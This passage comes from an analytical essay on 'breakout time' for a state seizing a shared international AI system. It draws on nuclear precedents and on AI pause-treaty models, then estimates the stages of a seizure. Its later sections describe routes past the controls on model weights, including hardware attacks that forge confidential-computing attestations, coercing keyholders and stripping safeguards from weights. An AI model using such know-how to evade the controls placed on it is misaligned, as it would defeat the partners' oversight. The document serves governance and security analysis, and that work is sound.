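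But this safeguard depended on Iranian engineers not improving. Iran had only 164 centrifuges when Forden began his work, and by June 2025 it had built up to around 22,000, including much better models, without a joint plant. Forden and Thomson conceded that Iranians would learn from sophisticated work alongside Western technicians, though they did not expect this to lead quickly to real expertise. An estimate of "many years" made in 2006 would have needed regular revision, probably always downwards.

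They accepted that a takeover was feasible but thought it unlikely, because Iran would be seizing the property of powerful governments and announcing a race for the bomb before it had one. If Iran wanted weapons, it would do better never to join. Thomson later returned to the objection in an open letter, arguing that the foreign staff and the sealed technology would make a takeover harder.

Nephew and Clawson doubt that foreign staff would help much. They think that even American inspectors could become hostages and human shields during a breakout, making it harder for the partners to attack. They advise calculating Iran's breakout time as if it could seize every centrifuge and all the uranium, whoever was in charge of them at the start and whatever financial, political or legal restrictions applied. That is sound advice for restrictions such as company shares or treaty clauses, but a device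 that wrecks the centrifuge deserves some credit if the partners have good evidence that it works. They would have to collect this evidence beforehand, with the host watching.

In 2015 researchers at Princeton proposed that Iran's neighbours and one or more of the powers negotiating with it buy a share of its main enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Princeton SPIA's *After the Deal* (2015). In 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium. A senior Iranian official told Axios that Iran was open to the idea only if the plant was on its own territory (*Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). An Iranian proposal would have stationed partners' representatives permanently at the site, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Ten days after the Axios report, Israel began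 bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

Diplomacy continued after the bombing. Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former Iranian vice-president, promoted a regional scheme in Hiroshima that November, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. A year later Tehran was considering new proposals from Qatar, the chief mediator, according to the Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026).

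### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

Ukraine between 1991 and 1994 is the closest precedent for a holder with a finished system that it cannot use. When the Soviet Union broke up, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on Ukrainian soil. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range weapons. But Moscow kept the codes and the authority to launch the missiles.

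In December 1991, Secretary of State James Baker said the United States wanted the Soviet arsenal to stay under "a single unified authority", which could rest on collective decision-making. Later that month, the four republics with strategic weapons agreed in Minsk that the Russian president would use them only with the consent of the other three leaders. But Ukraine's veto depended largely on Moscow keeping its word, because the launch system was still Russian.

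Most of the shorter-range weapons left Ukraine within months. A Ukrainian witness told RFE/RL that some commanders still answered to Moscow, so officers shipped the weapons out when their superiors ordered it. The government in Kyiv controlled the territory but not yet the chain of command. Over the next two years, most of the forces in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new state, and the guards and bomber crews came under its orders.

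Ukraine's claims to the weapons expanded as its control on the ground grew. In December 1992 the foreign ministry asserted a right to own every component of the warheads, according to Russia in Global Affairs. Parliament declared ownership of the weapons in July 1993, when, according to War on the Rocks, it seemed far from certain that Ukraine would give them up.

Estimates of how long Ukraine needed varied widely. Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was working as hard as it could to break the codes and would need six months to a year. Other estimates in late 1993 put success between December 1993 and March 1994. In later commentary on the decision to disarm, Budjeryn put the time at 12 to 18 months. Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Getting past the codes on a bomb in a depot is a smaller task than taking full operational control of an arsenal,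 which also requires targets, communications, trained crews and a working chain of command.

The Russian officers who gave estimates wanted the weapons back in Russia, and an imminent Ukrainian bomb was a good argument for returning them quickly. *Time* concluded that there was little doubt Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, which turned out to be wrong. From archives and interviews with people involved, Budjeryn concluded that Ukraine's ownership claims were never an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent. If she is right, the figures describe what Ukraine could have done if it had tried, but the partners had no reliable way to know at the time that it was not trying.

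Experts disagreed about how much control Moscow still had. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, testified in 1993 that a senior Russian general had said Russia had in effect lost control of the weapons in Ukraine. Blair also reported that the bomber crews and warhead-handling units had joined the Ukrainian forces, while Moscow kept operational control of the missile forces. The bypass time was therefore probably shorter for a cruise missile in a depot than for a missile in its silo. A single figure for the whole arsenal would have hidden this difference, and the shorter time mattered more to Russia because the air-launched weapons were the ones that could reach it.

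A design bureau and factory in Dnipro had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, so Ukraine had engineers who understood them well. It had no complete programme for making warheads, though, and would have struggled to replace the ones it had as they aged. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Moscow had always run warhead maintenance, and emergency work had to take place at the manufacturer's site. By the time of the *Time* report, Ukraine had also stopped letting Russian engineers service the missiles. Even with the codes, its arsenal would have slowly deteriorated. Model weights do not decay, so a holder that seized an AI system would not be under the same pressure, although rivals might overtake the model.

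In response, the United States and its allies tied diplomatic recognition to a pledge to disarm, and Congress set aside $400 million a year to help the former Soviet republics secure and dismantle weapons. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and received written assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom.

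Reaching that point had taken three years, twice the longest estimate of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons. The partners had time to negotiate mainly because Ukraine was willing to. A future holder may be less willing to negotiate, because Russia broke its assurances to Ukraine by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

### American bombs in allied countries

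The United States has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries since the 1950s. Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, allied pilots train to deliver some of these weapons in war, while American troops guard them in peacetime. Belgium, for example, has hosted them since 1963 and now has an estimated 10 to 15.

In 1960 members of Congress touring European bases found American bombs loaded on German aircraft, with a single American sentry beside them. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Early versions were little more than mechanical locks, but later ones are part of the weapon's electronics, and some weapons disable themselves if someone tampers with them.

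The locks are meant to give the United States time to recover or destroy a weapon that has fallen into the wrong hands. Washington does not publish how long it expects them to hold, and a single figure would not mean much, because the same lock would delay a state with its own weapons laboratories far less than one without them. A NATO host would start further behind than Ukraine, which had helped build the Soviet arsenal, because the weapons come from American laboratories and few of the host's engineers would know their design in detail. But hosts such as Germany have advanced industry and nuclear expertise, and could assign many good engineers to the problem.

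In a crisis, the United States has not relied on the locks alone. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and came close to war with Greece, American commanders removed nuclear weapons from both allies' alert aircraft. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States was thought to keep about 50 bombs in vaults under the aircraft shelters. They also arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of joining the plot. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, but the host government and a faction of its own forces briefly fought over the territory where they were stored.

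## Breakout time in proposals to pause or limit AI

Writers on AI governance have mostly applied breakout time to agreements between states to pause or limit AI development. There, it means how long a state that cheats would need to get from the AI the treaty permits to the AI it forbids. The estimates rest more on assumptions than on measurements, but the reasoning behind them is also useful for a shared system.

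### Pushing breakout time back

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions for governments and researchers. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They define breakout time as how long an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity. A state therefore has different breakout times for different activities, such as making AI chips in secret or building a hidden data centre, and each depends on what the state already has. One of their questions is how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

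The proposals don't estimate breakout time, but they do require that, if rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage, each can detect and stop dangerous development faster than any one country can break out. Where that is impossible, the parties can lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories, or by deleting the most capable models. The first would be like removing Iran's centrifuges, and the second like cutting its stock of enriched uranium.

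Barnett and Scher warn that rolling back chips may not be enough. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute", so countries might have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. They add that this would be hard to verify. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a few hidden kilograms are not enough for a bomb, but a country could keep an entire model by hiding one copy of a file.

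Deletion can also set a cheating party back only so far, because nobody can recall models whose weights are already public. Even if the parties destroyed all their private models, a cheater could start from the best public one.

One advocate of a pause has proposed a breakout time of at least two to three years, using the method of the Iran deal, which aimed for one year. The longer target leaves a margin for error because estimates for AI are very uncertain. If a planned three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to react, but a planned year might turn out to be four months. On this view, negotiators should balance limits on models against limits on chips to reach the target. A stronger permitted model would require a lower limit on chips, and if someone published a more efficient training method, the permitted level would have to come down.

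The argument for a wide margin is that AI progress speeds itself up. Each model helps researchers build the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. Uranium enrichment lacks this feedback, since having half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't speed up production of the other half.

The contrast is sound but easy to overstate, because the later stages of enrichment also take less work than the first. Anyone can calculate that saving in advance from the physics, whereas how much a given AI model shortens the work on its successor has to be measured and changes with each model.

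### Why the time shrinks while everyone complies

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how breakout time would change during a pause. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI, and the follower then resumes in secret. Gan calls the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level the catch-up time.

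The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed $a$, and it picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap starts at $G_0$ and the leader stands still, the catch-up time is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the gap is six steps and the follower initially covers one step a month, 0.8 of it through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research. The follower needs about 12 months to close the gap, rather than the six it would take at its initial pace, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy, leaving more of the progress to its own slow research.

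Gan then adds growth in compute. The parties have stopped training better models but keep building data centres, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would be twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. In the example, raising the follower's research speed from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, and raising it to 0.8 cuts it to about five. Gan's full model, which also includes compute growth during the breakout and faster research from better AI, gives 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 after two.

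A follower's catch-up time does not halve each year because buying chips does not speed up diffusion. It would fall much more quickly if the follower relied entirely on its own research.

The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout the pause, so an inspector who checked only the models would report perfect compliance even as the leader's time to respond to a breakout shrank. Gan gives the example of a treaty that requires the parties to detect a violation within a year. That is fast enough at the start, but if the follower broke out after 12 months of compliance and the inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

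The rest of the paper asks how long such a pause could last. Each government receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not react in time. A cheat that is caught falls back to the race. If the chance of being caught in time is $p$, compliance pays as long as

$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0p \leq 2.5$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, the inspectors have to be quicker to keep the chance that high.

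| Months of compliance before the breakout | Compute compared with the start | Catch-up time | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 2× | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 4× | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 8× | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 16× | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Quicker inspection costs more, and neither government will pay more for it than it gains from the pause. At the cost Gan assumes, the quickest inspection they would buy takes 18 months on average to find a secret programme. In the table, that point comes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, and after that the agreement costs more than it is worth. The pause could last until at least month 31.8 if inspection cost half as much, but could never begin if inspection cost twice as much. If the leader took two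 months to restart its own programme, the limit would come at month 10.9.

These dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection as illustrations, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own plan calls for a five-year pause. Even where the agreement holds, a government that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time, because the inspections only have to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that regarded a rival's breakout as a disaster would want much better odds. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much inspection, more than three times what the parties would pay for at the start of the pause.

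The threat to restart is also weaker than the payoffs above imply, because the risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario are much higher. Given those risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so the threat would not deter anyone. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

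The shrinking itself is a more robust result. It appears in every variation Gan tried that left any time to respond, including one where the two countries start level. But it depends on compute continuing to grow. In Gan's equations, a treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep the catch-up time constant. This is a reason to take Barnett and Scher's proposal to roll back chips seriously, even if it is not enough alone.

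### Notice periods

A state can also leave a treaty lawfully, usually after giving notice. If it may build whatever it likes once the notice runs out, the notice period is extra warning on top of its breakout time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a limit somewhat below what some well-known 2025 models had used, and would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-class chips under monitoring. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that time, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, under the other parties' supervision. If it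 later tried to develop superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use force against it.

Requiring a withdrawing state to surrender its chips matters more than the length of the notice period. Otherwise, the state could spend the year preparing and begin its breakout on the last day with all its chips. Surrendering them would leave it with almost no compute and a much longer breakout time than when it gave notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They chose the one-year notice period from the range in existing treaties, such as 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and one year in the Outer Space Treaty.

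Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also recommends four months, but for a different reason. He imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty's restrictions in time to stay ahead of that country. Finke bases his figure on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of 86 that two political scientists compared.

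The two proposals differ because they guard against different dangers. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that leaves the agreement, so they want a long notice period. Finke worries about a state that never joined, in which case a long notice period would keep the members bound to the agreement. His figure must also fall whenever construction gets faster.

Notice periods for leaving older treaties vary widely. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years, the 1991 START treaty six months, and New START three. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months and does not release a state that is at war when the period ends. But a notice period delays only a state that is willing to wait. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it just before the period ended. In 2003 it declared that it would be out the next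 day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Many governments still do not accept that it left, but it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

These proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and many people think the comparison is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary published days after the American strikes on Iran, gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium or plutonium, which a few suppliers can withhold, because chips are smuggled, rivals will learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Third, AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, whereas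 a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She lists further differences between nuclear technology and AI, such as the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks, and does not dispute them. But she argues that most of the useful work does not require the two to be closely similar. Researchers can use nuclear history to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, learn what is likely to fail, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. They also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

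This defends studying nuclear history well, but it is less convincing as a defence of borrowing a number from it. Breakout time is calculated from inputs, so each objection has to be tested against those inputs.

Negotiators can do without a material that nobody else can get, as long as they have one they can count. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear verification, which concluded that the problems for AI might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. But chip counts become meaningless if better algorithms keep changing how many chips a dangerous system requires, which is a reason to revise the estimate often and widen the margin.

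A country that scrapped its AI chips to lengthen breakout time would also lose their use in medical research, software and many other fields, whereas Iran's centrifuges had few uses besides enriching uranium. Governments may therefore accept a shorter breakout time for AI than they would like.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI has no clear threshold. Breakout time cannot be calculated without an end point, like the 25 kilograms used for uranium, so Gan has to choose one. He counts the follower as having broken out when it passes the leader's frozen level, yet in his own model a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts. For two countries that start out equal, he counts a breakout as decisive once the cheat has made a certain number of months of progress, and that number determines whether an agreement can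 work. At his assumed cost of inspection, no agreement can work if the threshold is six months, but one can last until month 12.4 if the threshold is 12 months and until month 22.8 if it is 18.

AI negotiators could agree on a conventional end point, as states did for uranium, but it would rest less on physics and be easier to dispute.

### A system that already exists

A state that breaks a pause still has to build what the treaty forbids. It needs chips that inspectors do not know about, researchers who keep quiet and months of work, and each of these gives the other parties a chance to notice. Gan's 12 months consist entirely of this building work.

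The holder of a shared AI system would not have to build the model, since it lacks only control. Its breakout time is the time it needs to bypass the controls on the system plus the time it then needs to act decisively, and neither necessarily depends on how long the model took to build.

A pause could make seizure more tempting. Barnett and Scher consider allowing one closely monitored international project to continue while everyone else stops, and Scher and colleagues make such a project one of the conditions for ending their treaty. The shared system would then be the only one above the permitted level. If the holder seized it, the partners would have to begin their own breakout to match it. The more the treaty had lengthened everyone's breakout time, the longer the holder would stay ahead.

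## The stages of a seizure and how to add them up

To seize a shared AI system, a holder must take the sites, get past the controls, make the system work for it alone, and use it until the partners can no longer reverse the outcome. To estimate breakout time, the partners estimate how many days each stage would take and work out how the stages combine.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a shared AI system. MacAskill's note for Forethought gives no figure for how long an American takeover would last or how much time its controls would add. The nearest published figures are Gan's catch-up times for a pause. An example with assumed numbers can still show how the estimate works.

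| Stage | Assumed time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the sites and cutting outside links | 1 day | 1 day |
| Getting past the controls (bypass time) | 60 days | 61 days |
| Restoring the system to full use under the holder's orders | 20 days | 81 days |
| Using it for decisive action | 180 days | 261 days |

Taking the sites is quick because they are on the holder's territory and its guards may already be guarding them. The holder removes the partners' staff and cuts the network links so nobody outside can monitor the sites or send a shutdown command. In MacAskill's design, an American seizure would capture only the half of the chips on US soil.

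Bypass time ends when the holder has readable weights and chips that will run them. The system may still be unfit for the holder's purposes, since engineers may have to repair damaged machines and the model may resist. MacAskill's draft treaty requires rules for the AI's behaviour, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. It also requires that nobody could realistically make the models unsafe by altering them. A holder would have to undo both protections. Gekker and colleagues warn that whoever obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards, many of which are in the weights.

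Decisive action takes up more than two-thirds of the 261 days, so an error in estimating its length matters most. If that stage turns out to be a third shorter than the partners estimated, they lose 60 days, as much as the controls were supposed to give them.

### Overlapping stages

Adding up the stages gives the total time only if the holder finishes each one before starting the next. Project managers use the critical path method when tasks can overlap. They list the tasks, give each a duration and note which tasks must wait for others. The project then lasts as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path.

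*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) applies the method to a state secretly making its first nuclear weapons. The modeled project has about 200 tasks and takes 338 weeks. One task, acquiring hafnia crucibles, has 24 weeks of slack, so an embargo that held up the crucibles for 20 weeks would not delay the weapon.

In a seizure, the main question is which tasks need readable weights. Suppose that 15 of the 20 days of restoration go on repairing machines and power supplies, which engineers can do while others work on the controls. Only the last five days, for retraining the model, need the weights. Suppose also that 60 of the 180 days of decisive action go on preparation, such as training operators, which can start at once. Breakout time is then

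$$T = t_{\text{sites}} + \max(t_{\text{bypass}},\, t_{\text{repair}}) + t_{\text{retrain}} + t_{\text{act}} = 1 + 60 + 5 + 120 = 186 \text{ days}$$

which is 75 days less than the simple sum. Repair has 45 days of slack, so partners who slowed it by 30 days would gain nothing.

A kill switch that destroyed the chips could put repair on the critical path. If replacing the chips and machines took 120 days, about as long as the fastest data centre construction that Finke cites, the total would rise to 246 days. The kill switch would add 105 days to the repairs but only 60 to the seizure, because the holder would be working on the controls during the repairs. A holder with spare data centres elsewhere would be delayed much less.

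Extra money and staff also shorten the path, but only up to a point. When Harney and colleagues doubled every resource, the project still took 260 weeks, because each task has a minimum duration. Even a state that started with 300 kilograms of stolen highly enriched uranium would need 208 weeks to produce its first six weapons. Similarly, readable weights would eliminate the bypass time, but the holder would still have to complete the other stages of the seizure.

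### The quickest way past the controls

The holder has several ways to get past the controls and needs only one of them to work. It can try to unlock the system itself, for instance by extracting the key from the hardware. It can coerce or bribe enough keyholders to reach the quorum. Or it can leave the locked model alone and rebuild, training a replacement on its own chips. Bypass time is the shortest of the three:

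$$t_{\text{bypass}} = \min(t_{\text{unlock}},\, t_{\text{coerce}},\, t_{\text{rebuild}})$$

Suppose the routes take 60, 90 and 300 days, so bypass time is 60 days. If the partners install better tamper protection and unlocking takes 200 days instead of 60, bypass time rises by only 30 days, to 90, because the holder would turn to the keyholders.

The time a holder would need to rebuild the system sets a ceiling on bypass time. In this example, the partners could not get more than 300 days, even with perfect locks and keyholders who never give in. Two of MacAskill's proposals would raise the ceiling, though he makes them for other reasons. The project's training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and its members would stop training frontier models of their own. A holder trying to match the shared model would therefore need a great deal of compute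 and might have little recent practice at training such models.

The ceiling would probably fall as the holder acquired more chips. In Gan's model, the follower's initial catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. A holder differs from that follower because its staff may know exactly how the project trained the shared model but have no weights to start from. Still, the result suggests that a holder with a lot of compute could rebuild the model quickly, and better locks would not prevent this.

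Security engineers analyse such choices with attack trees, diagrams that break an attack down into steps and alternatives. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) defines the minimum time of an attack as the duration of the attacker's fastest plan. Each plan takes as long as its critical path, the chain of steps that must follow one another and together take the most time.

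A bank robbery illustrates the method. Breaking in takes 1.00 units of time and escaping takes 0.20. Cutting the safe open takes 0.67, for a total of 1.87. The robbers could instead get the key, which takes 0.50, and the combination, which takes 1.00. They can do both at the same time, so the total is 2.20. The minimum time is the shorter total, 1.87.

The quickest route past the controls is not always part of the quickest seizure, because the comparison covers whole plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an enclosure that destroys a chip when someone tampers with it. A holder that tried to unlock a system protected this way could have to replace many chips. Suppose unlocking took 60 days and restoration then took 20, while coercion took 70 days but left the machines intact, so that restoration took only five. The two stages would take 75 days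 with coercion and 80 with unlocking.

Estimators can also go wrong by analysing parts of a plan separately. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give an example with three steps that last 2, 3 and 4 and must happen in that order. Someone who timed the first two steps together and the last two together would get 5 and 7, keep the larger and conclude that the attack takes 7, when it actually takes 9. This mistake could easily happen in a seizure, because one team might count getting readable weights as the end of the break-in and another might count it as the start of the retraining.

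### When the clock starts

Breakout time starts when the holder decides to seize the system, but the partners can rarely observe that decision. In Ukraine's case, outsiders could not tell whether one had been made. The partners are more likely to detect the holder's first covert step, and they would almost certainly notice its first visible act, such as soldiers entering the data centre.

The 261-day example assumes that all three happen on the same day, but a careful holder would keep them apart. Suppose it spends 30 days planning after the decision, then works secretly on the controls for 60 days while appearing to comply, and only then sends in the soldiers.

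| Clock starts at | Calculation | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 30 + 60 + 1 + 20 + 180 | 291 days |
| The first covert step | 60 + 1 + 20 + 180 | 261 days |
| The first visible act | 1 + 20 + 180 | 201 days |

If the holder also completed its 60 days of preparation for decisive action in secret, only 141 days would remain after the soldiers arrived. In a sneak-out, the partners might see nothing until the decisive action.

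Response time must be measured from the same starting point as breakout time. Gan starts measuring when a country secretly resumes its research, so the others' response time includes the time they take to notice. They keep their lead only if the detection delay $D$ and the time $\ell$ they need to restart their own programme satisfy $D + \ell < T$, where $T$ is the catch-up time. If measurement starts at the first visible act, $D$ is close to zero. Partners who compared the 261 days with a response time that assumed they would notice immediately would overestimate the time they had to spare by 60 days.

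The most cautious approach is to count only the time after the first visible act and assume that the holder has already done everything it could hide, much as the IAEA does when it sets inspection deadlines. Even a holder with no plans to seize the system prepares to some extent by hosting it, because its engineers learn how the machines work by maintaining them, without breaking any rule.

Governments already have to think about this with ordinary data centres. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build leading AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that ordinary commercial decisions about location do not account for some security risks, including the host country's environment. These sites would not be shared systems, but their hosts would probably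 have years to learn how they work before any dispute.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody could know in advance that the controls would hold for exactly 60 days, so the partners can replace each number with a fast, a middle and a slow value and give each value a probability. Suppose the middle values are those in the example and have a probability of 50 per cent, while the fast and slow values have 25 per cent each. Suppose also that taking the sites always lasts one day.

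| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past the controls | 10 days | 60 days | 240 days |
| Restoring the system | 5 days | 20 days | 60 days |
| Decisive action | 30 days | 180 days | 400 days |

These values can combine in 27 ways. If the three stages are independent, the average breakout time is 317 days and the median is 261. But the holder finishes within 101 days in 9 per cent of cases and within 111 days in 16 per cent, so the tenth percentile is 111 days.

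The stages are unlikely to be independent. A holder with excellent engineers and plenty of chips would probably be fast at every stage, and a poorly prepared one slow at every stage. If the stages always went fast or slow together, the holder would finish in 46 days in a quarter of cases, and the tenth percentile would fall from 111 days to 46. The average would still be 317 days, so partners who looked only at the average would miss the change.

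The low percentile matters more than the average because extra time helps the partners little once they have enough to respond, while a fast seizure could lose them the system. If they needed 120 days to respond, a seizure that took 701 days would be no better for them than one that took 261. One that took 46 days would be over before they could respond. The average lets long seizures offset short ones, but partners can't use the spare time from a slow seizure to respond to a fast one. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga likewise describe security teams comparing their response time with the fastest viable attack.

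The holder also chooses whether and when to act, and probably knows its abilities better than the partners do. If it would seize the system only when it expected to finish quickly, actual seizures would be faster than the partners' full range of estimates suggests.

Uncertainty about how long each route takes also favours a holder that can try several at once. Suppose unlocking, coercion and rebuilding are each equally likely to take 60 or 120 days, independently of one another. Each takes 90 days on average, but a holder that tried all three at once would need an average of only 67.5 days, because there is a seven in eight chance that at least one takes 60 days. Trying all three takes more people and money, but the routes would draw on different specialists, so a large state could probably manage it.

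There are reasons not to plan only for the fastest case. If the stages are independent, all three are fast in only one case in 64. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga point out that when steps can fail, an attacker may have to trade speed against the chance of success. A holder might prefer a slower and safer plan, since a failed seizure would expose it and might make it lose the system.

Low estimates can also be dangerous, as the Arms Control Association warned about Iran, because governments can use them to justify an attack. A tenth percentile of 46 days would be a good reason to strengthen the controls or rehearse the response, but it would be very weak evidence about whether the holder intended to seize the system.

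## How long the controls would hold

The 60 days of bypass time in the example were an assumption, and the evidence for a real figure is incomplete. Researchers have timed attacks on the protected chips that cloud companies use today, but nobody appears to have tested a complete set of controls on a shared AI system against a government. The holder needs only one way past the controls, so good evidence that one of them is strong is not enough to estimate the bypass time.

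### Chips that keep the weights secret

Cloud companies protect data in use with confidential computing. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and shuts out the surrounding software, so that even the server's owner cannot read the data. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running, which a remote user can check. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. In a shared system, the partners could release the weights only to chips with a valid attestation, so the holder would have to attack the hardware to read them.

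In autumn 2025 two research groups published three such attacks, all of which need physical access to the server.

| Attack | Published | Servers affected | Cost of equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel, older memory | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel and AMD, older memory | under €50 | – |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD, current memory | under $1,000 | 3 to 15 minutes |

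*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the longer time for TEE.fail and the time for WireTap. Schneier quotes three minutes for TEE.fail. The difference hardly matters, because both figures cover only the time to run a finished attack and leave out the research behind it. A holder would not have to repeat most of that research, since the results are public.

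Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, brought it below $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted the key that signs attestations from a machine with Intel's highest trust status. With that key, they could run work on AI chips without any protection and still pass Nvidia's confidential computing check. A holder that did the same could show the partners valid attestations while the weights sat on unprotected chips. Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven.

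Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this weakness. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that it does not claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD announces no countermeasures for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory. The weakness will therefore remain for as long as the machines are in use.

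That position is reasonable for a cloud company's customers. An attacker would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks to reach a Google server, so the guards supply the protection that the chip lacks. In a shared AI system, the guards may work for the holder. The partners should probably expect ordinary confidential computing to delay a prepared holder for days, or perhaps hours.

### Hardware built to resist its owner

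These attacks reveal much less about hardware designed to withstand the person holding it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers have moved towards designs that slow the computer down very little, even if they resist physical attacks less well. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness they exploited to such a trade-off. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers encrypted memory more strongly but covered at most 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up the stronger method to cover a terabyte.

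Banks and governments keep their most important keys in purpose-built modules instead. The American standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, level 3 requires a module to wipe its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering, and level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM module.

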